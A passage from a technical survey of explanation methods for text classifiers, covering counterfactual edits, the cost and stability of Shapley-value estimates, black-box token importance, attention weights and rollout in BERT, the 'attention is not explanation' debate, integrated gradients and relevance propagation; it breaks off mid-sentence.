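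Masked fine-tuning, the earlier remedy for unfamiliar inputs, makes the questions harder to separate. For a text containing a [MASK], a perfectly fine-tuned model would output the probability of each label given the remaining words. If its outputs for complete texts were also perfect probabilities, this output would equal the average of its outputs over all plausible words in the masked position. Masking "stepping" would then change the output as little as input marginalization does. Real models only approximate this, but the better they handle missing words, the more their word scores measure what a word adds to its context.

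A method can also choose replacements for their meaning instead of their probability. *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (2025), which explains the output of generative models, uses a language model to supply neutral alternatives that keep the sentence grammatical. The paper acknowledges that neutrality is ambiguous, and also offers a version that uses antonyms. Replacing "wonderful" with an antonym would measure the effect of reversing the praise rather than removing it.

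### Edits that change the prediction

People often want to know what change to a text would make the model give a different answer. Counterfactual edits are small changes that do this. Unlike word scores, they can include words that were not in the original text.

Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, generate such edits for RoBERTa classifiers. They first train a language model, T5, to fill gaps in texts labelled with the class they belong to. To explain a prediction, MiCE then:

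1. Uses the classifier's gradients to find the most influential words, and masks some of them.
2. Gives T5 the masked text with the desired new label, and collects 15 suggestions for filling the gaps.
3. Runs the classifier on each suggestion and keeps the three that come closest to the new label.
4. Repeats this with different shares of masked words, up to 55%, looking for the smallest share that works.

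If no edit changes the prediction, MiCE starts another round from the best edits, up to a maximum of three rounds. It changed the prediction for every film review in the test while replacing 17% of the words on average. For multiple-choice questions about a passage, it succeeded in 92% of cases and changed 33% of the words.

In one enthusiastic review, MiCE changed only the rating at the end, from 7/10 to 4/10, and the classifier switched to "negative". Ross and colleagues examined 902 reviews where MiCE had changed at most 5% of the words. It replaced or inserted some words, including ratings, far more often than their frequency would suggest. This pattern across many reviews is good evidence that the classifier relied heavily on ratings. A single edit is weaker evidence, since other edits may work equally well. People who edited reviews to reverse their meaning mostly changed different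 words from MiCE. MiCE's edits are also not strictly minimal, since part of an edit might have been enough.

*Polyjuice* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2021) generates edits without using the classifier. It uses a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on pairs of similar sentences, and users can request a type of change, such as a negation or a deletion. The classifier then labels each edited text. Since some edits change the prediction and others don't, the results can also expose misleading word scores.

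One example is a classifier that detects duplicate questions. It was 98.2% confident that "How can I help a friend experiencing serious depression?" and "How do I help a friend who is in depression?" were duplicates. SHAP gave "friend" in the second question a low score, but changing it to "woman" reversed the prediction. Changing "in depression" to "suicidal" did not reverse it, even though SHAP had scored those words higher. SHAP measured the effect of hiding the words, which can differ greatly from the effect of replacing them with particular alternatives.

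Wu and colleagues asked 13 graduate students to study the classifier's SHAP scores, try their own edits, and then predict its output for other edited questions. When the edits were chosen because they contradicted the scores, the students were wrong 45% of the time, close to guessing. This selection made errors likely, so the result is weak evidence of how often the scores mislead people. It does show that edits can reveal behaviour that the students had missed after studying the scores and experimenting themselves.

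Newer methods have large language models write the edits. *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) lets the language model try again after each failure, with feedback on its last attempt, and stops as soon as the prediction changes. With Llama 3.3 and feedback in plain English, repeated attempts changed a BERT classifier's label for 90% of news articles, compared with 42% for a single request, but the edited articles were less similar to the originals. For sentence pairs in which Llama could edit only the first sentence, the rates were 57% and 40%, respectively.

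Wang and colleagues also tried word scores as feedback, telling a smaller language model which words mattered most to the classifier. For news articles, the success rate was 80.2% when they named the words with the highest SHAP scores and 79.4% when they named random words. For the first sentence of a pair, random words did better, at 67.2% against 58.7%. They suspect the language models often rephrased whole sentences instead of changing only the named words, so these figures are weak evidence against the scores.

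## Model size, text length and the cost of an explanation

The compute needed for an explanation is roughly the number of times the classifier runs multiplied by the compute per run. One BERT prediction takes little compute, but an explanation can require a very large number of them. Input marginalization tries 791 candidate words per position on average, so a film review of 20 tokens takes nearly 16,000 runs. Most ways of reducing the number of runs either make the scores less accurate or change what they measure.

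### Runs of the model and the cost of each

Leave-one-out needs one run of the model for the full text and one for each token. Permutation sampling needs about as many runs for each random order as the text has tokens. Exact Shapley values need twice as many runs for each extra token.

| Method | 14 tokens | 20 tokens | 300 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 15 | 21 | 301 |
| Permutation sampling, 25 orders | about 350 | about 500 | about 7,500 |
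| LIME, default | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Exact Shapley values | 16,384 | 1,048,576 | about 2 × 10⁹⁰ |

At 0.015 seconds per run, computing exact values takes about four minutes for 14 tokens and over four hours for 20. Yang and colleagues point out that the exact calculation is NP-hard, so a shortcut that works for every model is unlikely to exist.

Text length also affects how much computation each run needs. Every token attends to every other, so the computation for attention grows with the square of the length. The rest, mainly multiplication by the learned matrices, grows in proportion to the length. In BERT-base, attention takes about $n/4608$ times as much computation as the rest for a text of *n* tokens, or one ninth as much at BERT's limit of 512. Doubling a text from 256 to 512 tokens therefore multiplies the computation per run by about 2.1. With permutation sampling, the number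 of runs also doubles, so the whole explanation takes about 4.2 times as much computation.

A larger model requires more computation for each run, but the number of runs in the table stays the same. BERT-large requires about 3.6 times as much arithmetic per token as BERT-base.

### KernelSHAP with different random seeds

In 2023, Yang and colleagues tested how much Shapley value estimates depend on the choice of altered texts, which is determined by the random seed. They explained the predictions of fine-tuned BERT-base classifiers on 500 Yelp restaurant reviews and 500 sentence pairs from MNLI, a dataset with the same task as SNLI. They repeated every explanation with five seeds on an Nvidia A100 processor.

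To compare two repeats, they used Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. They also counted how many of the top five tokens the repeats had in common. These are the results for Yelp:

| Method | Rank correlation between seeds | Top-five tokens in common | Seconds per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 25 samples | 0.04 | 0.43 | 1.92 |
| KernelSHAP, 200 samples | 0.16 | 1.09 | 3.47 |
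| KernelSHAP, 2,000 samples | 0.37 | 2.45 | 33.40 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 samples | 0.63 | 3.73 | 123.29 |
| Permutation sampling, 25 orders | 0.84 | 3.41 | 183.72 |

The first three sample sizes are typical of published work. With 200 samples, two explanations of a single prediction agreed on about one of the five most important tokens.

Some of this disagreement is harmless because the rank correlation also counts the order of words that hardly matter, but the overlap is also low among the top five words, which are the ones people read. With 8,000 samples, KernelSHAP was more consistent about the top five than permutation sampling and took a third less time. On MNLI it also matched permutation sampling on the full ranking, with a correlation of 0.76 in 89 seconds against 0.75 in 128 seconds. In these tests, permutation sampling was therefore better only at ranking all the tokens of a Yelp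 review.

The times depend on the hardware and software. KernelSHAP with 8,000 samples took about 15 milliseconds per run on Yelp and 11 on MNLI, although MNLI's sentence pairs are mostly much shorter than Yelp reviews. This suggests that much of the time was fixed overhead, which a program could reduce by running many altered texts together. Faster software would not improve the correlations for a given sample size, though. Yang's dissertation *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reprints the results unchanged, and the tests still cover only models based on BERT.

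### Long texts and misleading squared errors

Rankings were much less stable for texts of 20 tokens than for shorter ones, and generally even less stable for longer texts. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because a single word or short phrase can decide the label. A good estimate needs a sample of altered texts that includes each such word or phrase, but a longer text has more of them, so any particular one is less likely to appear in the sample.

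KernelSHAP also has more scores to estimate. For a review of 100 tokens, 25 samples give its regression far fewer measurements than unknowns, so many different sets of scores fit the measurements equally well.

Researchers often judge estimates by their mean squared error, which can hide this instability. On Yelp, the mean squared difference between repeats with 25 samples rounded to 0.00, the lowest of any setting, yet the rankings were almost unrelated. With 200 samples, the difference was 0.82, although the rankings were slightly more stable.

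A small squared error is easy to achieve when the scores themselves are small. Suppose the scores of a 100-token review add up to 0.5, so the average score is 0.005. If two repeats differ by 0.005 on every token, the mean squared difference is 0.000025, which rounds to 0.00. But each difference is as large as the average score, so the two token rankings could be completely different.

### Training a model to predict the scores

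One way to avoid thousands of runs per text is to calculate good scores for a set of texts once, then train another model to predict them. Yang and colleagues trained a BERT model with one output per token on scores from permutation sampling with 25 orders. Their model scores a new text in less than 50 milliseconds, about 60 times faster than KernelSHAP with 200 samples.

The table shows how closely each method's rankings matched the permutation-sampling scores. Those scores are themselves estimates, so even a second run of permutation sampling with a different seed did not match them perfectly.

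| Method | Yelp | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 200 samples | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 samples | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 samples | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Permutation sampling, 3 orders | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Trained predictor | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Permutation sampling, 25 orders, another seed | 0.84 | 0.75 |

On Yelp, the predictor did about as well as using three random orders, which would take around 22 seconds. It did less well on MNLI. Masking the tokens it scored highest lowered accuracy more than masking those chosen by KernelSHAP with 200 samples, but less than masking those chosen by KernelSHAP with 2,000.

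About 5,000 Yelp reviews were enough to train the predictor to perform well, but their scores must be calculated before training. At 184 seconds per review, this takes about 255 hours on one processor. The predictor then saves about 3.4 seconds per review compared with KernelSHAP at 200 samples, so it takes about 270,000 reviews to recover that time. Compared with permutation sampling, it takes far fewer. Each new classifier also requires a new predictor.

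The predictor gives the same scores every time, but the scores from two predictors trained on the same data with different seeds had a correlation of only 0.76 on Yelp and 0.77 on MNLI.

A more basic weakness is that the predictor never runs the classifier on the text it explains. It learns which words usually receive high scores in which contexts, so it works badly when the classifier does something unusual, and unusual predictions are often the ones people want explained. In "Wonderful, another hour of my life gone", the predictor might give "wonderful" its usual positive score however the classifier used the word. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the predictor can miss important words, such as rare ones, and suggest combining it with a little sampling. Adding two random orders raised the predictor's correlation on Yelp to 0.64, compared with 0.52 for two orders alone.

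*PLEX* (Rahulamathavan, Farooq and De Silva, 2025) uses the classifier's internal vectors instead. It runs the text through the fine-tuned model once and takes the final vectors for [CLS] and each word. A small network transforms these vectors, and each word's score is the cosine similarity between its new vector and that of [CLS]. Training adjusts the network so that these similarities match scores from LIME or SHAP, with more weight on words whose LIME or SHAP scores are far from zero.

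PLEX was tested on BERT and RoBERTa classifiers for emotions, depression and two kinds of fake news. Each task used 400 training sentences per class. Calculating the scores took about one hour with LIME or three hours with SHAP, and training took another six hours. After that, PLEX took 0.52 seconds per explanation for short sentences and the smaller BERT models, while LIME and SHAP took 5.67 seconds with only 256 altered texts.

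In the emotion task, PLEX and LIME chose the same top word almost 80% of the time. Their top two words overlapped by 55% and their top three by about 50%. Removing the top one to four words chosen by PLEX, LIME or SHAP lowered accuracy by similar amounts. PLEX therefore seems to find many of the same influential words, but it is less reliable for their exact order. It also needs the classifier's internal vectors, which commercial interfaces rarely provide.

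Any predictor trained on LIME or SHAP scores learns their systematic errors, though it can average out random sampling errors, which differ from one training text to the next. For example, if [MASK] pushes a classifier towards "negative", it distorts the training scores consistently, and the predictor will reproduce the distortion. Close agreement between PLEX and LIME therefore shows that PLEX reproduces LIME's scores well, but it can't show that either method is faithful.

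### More accurate estimates from the same runs

Another approach is to choose the altered texts better and extract more information from each run. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, start by splitting the classifier's output into two parts. Here $N \setminus S$ is the altered text that contains exactly the words missing from *S*:

$$v_{\text{odd}}(S) = \frac{v(S) - v(N \setminus S)}{2}, \qquad v_{\text{even}}(S) = \frac{v(S) + v(N \setminus S)}{2}$$

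Shapley values depend only on the odd part. In the "not good" example, the even part is 0.3 for the full text and the empty text, and 0.6 for either word alone. Adding "good" first raises it by 0.3, and adding "good" second lowers it by 0.3. These changes average to zero, so the even part contributes nothing to the Shapley value of "good".

Many programs already use paired sampling, which means that whenever they run the classifier on *S*, they also run it on $N \setminus S$. Fumagalli and colleagues proved that these pairs let a regression fit the odd and even parts separately. This explains why paired sampling often reduces the error. Their own estimator, OddSHAP, uses it in three steps:

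1. Run the classifier on random pairs of altered texts.
2. Fit an ensemble of decision trees to the outputs, and use it to find the most important groups with an odd number of words.
3. Fit a regression to single words and these groups, then calculate Shapley values from its coefficients.

A test of OddSHAP on DistilBERT used film-review excerpts of 14 tokens, short enough to find the true Shapley values by running the model on all 16,384 versions of each excerpt. With 1,440 runs, OddSHAP's typical error per token was about 0.007, compared with 0.025 for permutation sampling and 0.009 for LeverageSHAP, an improved form of KernelSHAP. An earlier method, RegressionMSR, did slightly better than OddSHAP, at about 0.006.

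OddSHAP had clearer advantages on problems with 30 to 101 features, but those problems used tabular data and tree-based models, and it is unclear whether these advantages extend to long reviews. OddSHAP also needs more than ten runs per feature before it can use groups of words, so a 300-token review would require over 3,000 runs.

A competing method in the same test makes a stronger simplifying assumption, that interactions among five or more features are zero, which lets it use a small, fixed set of altered inputs. It beat OddSHAP on most of the tree-based models, but on DistilBERT its mean squared error was about 35 times OddSHAP's. Fumagalli and colleagues attribute this difference to large interactions in deep networks that tree models mostly lack.

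### Finding a few important groups of words

Estimating interactions directly takes even more computation than estimating one score per word. A 100-word text has 4,950 pairs of words and 161,700 groups of three. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) makes the search manageable by assuming that only a few groups have a large effect.

SPEX chooses which words to mask using an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering messages from noisy signals. Each important group of words leaves a distinctive pattern in the outputs, which the decoding algorithm uses to identify the group. For 100 words and groups of up to five, this takes about 20,000 runs. The number of runs grows with the logarithm of the text's length, so 1,000 words would need about one and a half times as many. Earlier methods that examine every group became impractical at around 20 words.

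In tests that included a DistilBERT review classifier, SPEX predicted outputs for new altered texts up to 20% better than methods that give each word a single score. Kang and colleagues warn that it can fail if the model has many important interactions instead of a few.

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut the number of runs by about a factor of ten with *ProxySPEX*. They noticed that when a large group of words has a strong effect, its smaller subgroups usually do too. Decision trees find such patterns well because they add one word at a time. ProxySPEX therefore fits trees to the model's outputs for randomly masked texts and reads the important groups from the trees.

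ProxySPEX was about three times faster than SPEX overall for DistilBERT on reviews of 256 to 512 words, but it still needs many model runs. Butler and colleagues used between 2 and 8 times $n \log_2 n$ runs for a text of *n* words, which is about 9,200 to 36,900 for 512 words. The method also works less well if large groups of words matter but their subgroups don't. A good description of the model's behaviour took around 200 coefficients, too many to take in at a glance.

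### Scoring sentences before words

Scoring whole sentences takes far fewer runs than scoring words but gives less detail. Kang and colleagues cite two methods that start with large units such as paragraphs and then divide them into sentences or words. In a 300-word review with 15 sentences of 20 words each, splitting only the two highest-scored sentences into words would leave 53 units to score instead of 300. Permutation sampling with 25 orders would need about 1,300 runs for these units, compared with 7,500 for all the words.

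This way of reducing computation depends on the first round finding the right sentences. The sentence "The food was wonderful and the service was dreadful" might score near zero because its two halves cancel out. The program would then never examine "wonderful" or "dreadful", even if both strongly affected the classifier.

### Larger models and models that return only text

A default LIME explanation takes 5,000 runs of the model, which would cost three to five cents with a fine-tuned BERT model. At the prices Valdes Gonzalez reported for classifying news with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same number of runs would cost about $1.40 to $6.40. Methods that need fewer runs therefore matter much more for large generative models than for BERT.

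A written answer also has to be converted to a number before any of these methods can score it. If the model's probabilities are available, one solution is to measure the probability the model assigns to its original answer after each change to the prompt. Kang and colleagues did something similar with a closed model, GPT-4o mini, and a trick question in which a runaway trolley is heading away from five people. Asked whether "You should not pull the lever" was true or false, the model wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time.

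Kang and colleagues explained the model's raw score for "true". SHAP gave the two occurrences of "trolley" the most negative scores. SPEX found a negative interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley". They suggest that the model may have overfitted to the familiar version of the puzzle, where pulling the lever saves people. This is plausible, but it is based on a single question.

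Some interfaces return only text, and the same prompt can produce a different answer each time. If changing a word changes the answer, this may just be chance. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, deal with this by comparing many answers. They replace a word with close alternatives, such as synonyms, and by default collect 40 answers to each version of the prompt. Another model turns every answer into a vector, so that answers with similar meanings are close together. If *Y* is the set of answers to the original prompt and *Y′* the set for the altered one, the effect of the change is

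$$E = 2\,\overline{d(Y, Y')} - \overline{d(Y, Y)} - \overline{d(Y', Y')}$$

where each bar is the average distance between answers from the two sets. *E* is large when the answers to the two prompts differ more from each other than answers to the same prompt do. To test whether chance could explain the difference, the method shuffles all the answers between the two sets many times and recalculates *E*.

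Explaining a 50-word prompt with three alternatives for each word requires 6,040 answers. The score also measures how sensitive the answers are to small changes in wording, so an essential word can still score low if its synonyms work equally well.

Rauba and colleagues compared seven models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which newer models have since replaced. The word rankings differed greatly between models, with a correlation of 0.14 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and at most 0.44 for any pair. They interpret this as a real difference between the models. However, in their medical example, none of the five top-scored words had a statistically significant effect. If most effects are too small to distinguish from chance, the rankings would differ even between models that respond to the prompt in the same way.

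## What context does to a word inside BERT

A developer who runs a BERT classifier locally can read every attention weight and vector it computes. Methods that explain a prediction from these numbers often need only one or two passes through the model, and most never alter the text. But after the first layer, the vector at a word's position also contains information about the rest of the text, so the developer may learn little about the word from a number attached to that position.

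### How much of a word remains in its vector

In "The service was slow but the food was wonderful", "wonderful" is in position 10. From the second layer onwards, attention averages vectors that are already mixtures, so "wonderful" can have less and less influence on the vector at its own position.

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured this mixing in BERT-base without fine-tuning. They used 408 examples from a dataset of paraphrases, with an average of 58 tokens each. Let $x_i$ be the input vector of token *i* and $h_j^{\ell}$ the vector at position *j* after layer $\ell$. They calculated how much $h_j^{\ell}$ responds to a tiny change in each input vector, then divided by the total so that the shares sum to 1:

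$$c_{ij}^{\ell} = \frac{\lVert \partial h_j^{\ell} / \partial x_i \rVert}{\sum_k \lVert \partial h_j^{\ell} / \partial x_k \rVert}$$

A token's own share is $c_{jj}^{\ell}$, its influence on the vector at its own position.

| After layer | Median own share | Positions where another token has a larger share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

Much of the rest comes from nearby words. The closest neighbours contribute the most in every layer, though distant tokens gain influence in the later ones. [CLS] is an exception to this local pattern, which matters because the classifier bases its prediction on that token.

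The shares measure sensitivity to tiny changes, so they are not percentages of information. Removing a word changes its input vector a lot, so the effect may be quite different from an estimate based on the derivative. The shares will also be different in a fine-tuned classifier.

### Why a linear map can still identify the word

Brunner and colleagues also tested whether they could tell which token a vector started from. They trained a linear map to turn the vector at each position back into the original input vector. On sentences held out from training, they compared the map's output with every input vector in the same sentence and picked the closest by cosine similarity. For the last layer, this identified the right token 93% of the time.

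This result is compatible with the original token having only 10.7% of the influence. In a text of 58 tokens, an equal share would be 1.7%, so the original token still has about six times as much influence as an average one. The map also only has to select from the tokens of one sentence, not BERT's whole vocabulary.

More importantly, a linear map can discard the context. Suppose 100 of the 768 numbers in a vector encoded the original token and the other 668 encoded the rest of the sentence. A map that used only those 100 would identify every token, even though most of the vector described other words. BERT is unlikely to divide its vectors so neatly, but a linear map can also extract information that is spread over all 768 numbers.

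The figures support this explanation. At 30% of positions in the last layer, another token has the most influence on the vector, yet the map misidentifies only 7% of tokens. It must therefore correctly identify at least 23% of tokens where another token has more influence. Brunner and colleagues conclude that some information about identity survives the mixing, but leave open how identity and mixing are related.

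The input vectors also include position, so the map might identify tokens partly by where they were. Brunner and colleagues cite evidence that BERT discards much of its positional information after the third layer, so position probably doesn't explain the whole result. A map trained on the first layer identifies fewer than 70% of tokens in the last two layers, which shows that the form of the identity information changes with depth.

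It is therefore reasonable to label a heat map column "wonderful", but much less reasonable to attribute everything the classifier uses from that position to that word.

### Many attention patterns can give the same output

Another problem is that, in a long text, many different sets of attention weights produce the same head output, because that output is a weighted average of value vectors.

In a simplified example, three tokens have the single numbers 1, 2 and 3 as their values. Attention weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give an output of 2, and so do weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. Judging by the weights, the middle token matters most in the first case and least in the second, but the rest of the network receives the same output in both.

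Brunner and colleagues proved that this happens in BERT whenever the text is long enough. For a text of *n* tokens, let *T* be a matrix with one row per token, containing what the head would output if it attended only to that token. BERT's heads use value vectors of 64 numbers, so the rank of *T* is at most 64. If $\alpha$ is one token's row of attention weights, then changing it by $\delta$ has no effect on the output if

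$$\delta T = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_j \delta_j = 0$$

The second condition keeps the sum of the weights at 1. Together, the conditions give at most 65 independent equations with *n* unknowns, so there are solutions other than zero whenever *n* is greater than 65. The weights must also stay positive, and they do if the change is small enough, because softmax weights are always above zero. Infinitely many sets of weights therefore give the same output. At BERT's limit of 512 tokens, the weights can vary in at least 447 independent directions.

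The proof shows that part of the attention weights has no effect on the prediction. But it takes the value vectors as given and doesn't show that BERT's own queries and keys could produce the alternative weights, so it doesn't follow that a trained model might just as easily have used them.

Brunner and colleagues suggest subtracting that part. What remains is the effective attention:

$$\alpha^{\perp} = \alpha - \mathrm{Proj}_{\,\delta T = 0}(\alpha)$$

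In the example, both sets of weights have the same effective attention, about 0.14, 0.29 and 0.43. These numbers don't sum to 1, and in other cases some are negative, so they are harder to read as shares.

Effective attention changes some conclusions about BERT. Earlier researchers had noticed that heads in the middle layers attend strongly to the separator token, and suspected that this attention did nothing. This peak disappears in effective attention. Effective and ordinary attention are identical for texts shorter than 64 tokens and diverge as texts get longer, so the problem is serious for a long restaurant review. *Order in the Court* (2021), a comparison of explanation methods, mentions another fix, which accounts for the size of the transformed vectors as well as the attention they receive.

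### From attention weights to rollout

To turn attention into one score per word, someone must choose a layer and combine its heads. The usual choice is the attention from [CLS], averaged over the *K* heads or taken from whichever head gives the word most:

$$\alpha_j^{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\alpha_j^{(i)}, \qquad \alpha_j^{\text{max}} = \max_i \alpha_j^{(i)}$$

In BERT's last layer, these are weights on mixed vectors. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tried to trace the weights back to the input words with a method called attention rollout. Each layer adds the attention output to the vectors it received, so in simplified form $V_{\ell+1} = V_\ell + W_\ell V_\ell$, where $W_\ell$ contains the attention weights averaged over heads. Rollout rescales this so that each row sums to 1, then multiplies the layers together:

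$$A_\ell = 0.5\,W_\ell + 0.5\,I, \qquad R = A_L A_{L-1} \cdots A_1$$

In an invented example, a two-layer model reads [CLS], "not" and "good". In the first layer, "good" gives 0.8 of its attention to "not" and 0.2 to itself, while the other tokens attend only to themselves. In the second layer, [CLS] attends only to the position of "good", so the last layer's weights give "good" a score of 1 and "not" a score of 0. Rollout attributes half of the final [CLS] vector to the earlier [CLS] vector and half to the vector at the position of "good". That second vector is 0.6 "good" and 0.4 "not". This gives "good" a score of 0.3 and "not" a score of 0.2, so the explanation now includes "not".

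Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats attention weights as pipe capacities and calculates the maximum flow from each word to [CLS]. The narrowest pipe on a route limits how much that route can contribute, whereas rollout multiplies the weights along the route.

Rollout and flow both worked fairly well on a small six-layer transformer that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. The rank correlation with leave-one-out scores was 0.29 for the last layer's raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. Correlations with the model's gradients were 0.46, 0.54 and 0.61, in the same order. On a DistilBERT film-review classifier, however, most of the agreement with gradients disappeared, and the correlations fell to 0.09, 0.13 and 0.14. This test used only 100 texts, and gradients are an imperfect standard.

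Rollout ignores the value vectors, the feed-forward networks and the output layer. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) notes that the "influence" it measures is the propagation encoded by rollout, which may differ from what happens to the model's vectors. Rollout scores are also the same for every class, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out for image classifiers. In the restaurant review, "slow" and "wonderful" could both receive high scores, with no indication that they support opposite labels.

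High attention to a word also doesn't necessarily mean that the model acts on it. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined a generative model told not to use a certain word. In the cases where most failures occurred, the words "Do not" received 0.006 of the attention whether the model obeyed or not. The forbidden word in the instruction received 0.011 in failures and 0.012 in successes. These are averages over heads and layers, which could hide a difference in a few heads.

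### The dispute over attention as explanation

The argument about attention began with models simpler than BERT. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reported that attention weights often correlate only weakly with gradients, and that very different weights can give the same prediction. Their main models were LSTMs with a single attention layer on top.

For the first finding, they used Kendall's rank correlation, which has the same scale as Spearman's. The correlation between attention and leave-one-out scores averaged 0.27 to 0.32 for sentences from film reviews. For posts about hockey or baseball, it was only 0.06 for one class and 0.20 for the other.

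They also tried a model that processes each word separately, so that context cannot change a word's vector. Its attention weights agreed more closely with leave-one-out scores than the LSTM's did, with correlations about 0.375 higher on average across the datasets. This suggests that much of the disagreement between attention and leave-one-out arises because LSTMs mix words before the attention layer. BERT mixes words in every layer, so its attention weights should have the same problem.

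For the second finding, Jain and Wallace changed only the attention weights of trained models. Randomly shuffling the weights often made little difference. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the predicted probabilities by at most 0.01. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the new ones highlighted "was", but the output was 0.01 both times. Detecting diabetes in hospital notes was an exception. When the model found the disease, changing the weights usually changed the prediction, perhaps because a few words were decisive.

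Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the correlation results but object to the second experiment. The model computes its attention weights using parameters trained jointly with the rest of the model, but Jain and Wallace replaced the weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce the replacements. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that attention can be *an* explanation without being the only one.

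They first checked whether the tasks needed attention. On one set of news articles, forcing the model to attend equally to every word lowered its F1 score, a measure of accuracy, only from 0.964 to 0.960. Attention weights can't explain much about a model that does almost as well without them, so they dropped the two news tasks.

They then trained a complete model to imitate the original's predictions while using different attention:

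$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

The first term measures how far the new model's predictions $\hat y_a$ are from the original's $\hat y_b$, and the second favors attention weights that differ from the original's. With $\lambda = 0.001$ on long film reviews, the new model had an F1 score of 0.905, compared with 0.902 for the original, and their predicted probabilities differed by an average of 0.022. The distance between their attention weights was 0.615, out of a maximum of about 0.69. A model with similar predictions but very different attention was therefore possible, though such models were harder to find than the first experiment implied.

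Finally, they used each set of weights to guide a simple network that reads every word separately. The table shows its F1 scores.

| Source of the attention weights | Long film reviews | Film-review sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.863 | 0.812 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.888 | 0.817 |
| Original LSTM | 0.905 | 0.824 |
| Imitator | 0.700 | 0.592 |

The original weights clearly identify useful words, while the imitator's do not. But this is evidence about which words are informative for the task, because, as with the remove-and-retrain test, a second model can benefit from words the first did not rely on. The imitator also illustrates the danger, because it predicted well even though its attention was a poor guide to useful words.

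The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter say that whether attention counts as explanation depends on whether someone wants a plausible or a faithful account, and that their results should give pause to anyone looking for "one true, faithful interpretation". Jain and Wallace have the stronger case on faithfulness, which is the standard that matters when debugging a classifier.

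People still use the weaker claim that attention provides some useful explanation. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) defends this claim for attention over the sentences of a legal case by removing the sentences with the most attention and checking whether the prediction changes. This perturbation test would be informative whatever method had picked the sentences.

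### Gradients and integrated gradients

Gradients measure how the output responds to small changes in the input. For a word with input vector $x_j$, the gradient $\nabla_{x_j} f$ has 768 numbers in BERT-base. Taking its length gives a score that is never negative. Multiplying it by the input vector gives a signed score:

$$s_j = x_j \cdot \nabla_{x_j} f(x)$$

The gradient calculation works backwards through every layer to the input vectors, so it includes every route from the word to the output, and mixing is not the obstacle it is for attention weights. But a gradient measures the effect of tiny changes to a word's vector, not the effect of removing the word. If the classifier is already almost certain, removing "wonderful" might change its prediction even though a slight change to the word's vector does not.

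Integrated gradients addresses this by averaging the gradient over a path from a baseline *b* to the actual input. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, give the formula for one input number:

$$\mathrm{IG}_j = (x_j - b_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\big(b + t(x - b)\big)\,dt$$

For BERT, a word's score is the sum over the 768 numbers in its vector. Like Shapley values, the scores of all the words add up to $f(x) - f(b)$, the difference between the prediction and the baseline output.

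The function $x_1x_2$ from an earlier example shows how gradient times input differs from integrated gradients. At $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, both gradients are 1, so gradient times input gives each variable a score of 1, although the output is only 1. Integrated gradients, starting from zero, averages each gradient as it rises steadily from 0 to 1. This gives each variable a score of one half, the same as its Shapley value.

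Choosing a baseline again requires deciding what it means for a word to be absent. The baseline could be a zero vector, the vector for [MASK] or the padding vector, and each may give different scores. The path also passes through vectors that correspond to no token, such as the midpoint between "wonderful" and [MASK]. Although the text stays the same, the model still processes inputs unlike those in its training data.

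### Relevance propagation

Relevance propagation starts with the output score and divides it among the numbers in the layer below, according to how much each contributed. It repeats this until it reaches the input. If $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of number *i* to number *j* in the next layer, the basic rule is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj}}\,R_j$$

where $R_j$ is the relevance that *j* has already received. Suppose two inputs contribute 3 and −1 to a number with a relevance of 1. The total contribution is 2, so the inputs receive 1.5 and −0.5. Apart from corrections for bias terms and rounding, the total relevance stays the same at each step.

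The rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. With contributions of 3 and −2.9, the relevances would be 30 and −29. Practical versions therefore add a small number to the denominator or treat positive and negative contributions differently, and these choices affect the word scores.

Self-attention multiplies attention weights by value vectors, and both depend on the words, so relevance propagation must also choose how to divide relevance between them. A common solution is to treat the weights as constants and send all the relevance through the values. The word "not" then gets credit for the information it passes on, but none for changing how much attention other words receive. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* mentions a variant that combines relevance propagation with the gradients of the attention weights.

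Like gradients, relevance propagation follows the calculation back to the input vectors, so it doesn't depend on position 10 still representing "wonderful". It gives more detail about the route than a perturbation method, but that detail depends on the rule used to divide the credit.

### Three explanations of the same small transformer

Lopardo and colleagues compared these approaches mathematically in the single-layer classifier described earlier, for which they also derived the LIME scores. With one head, the gradient for word *j* is

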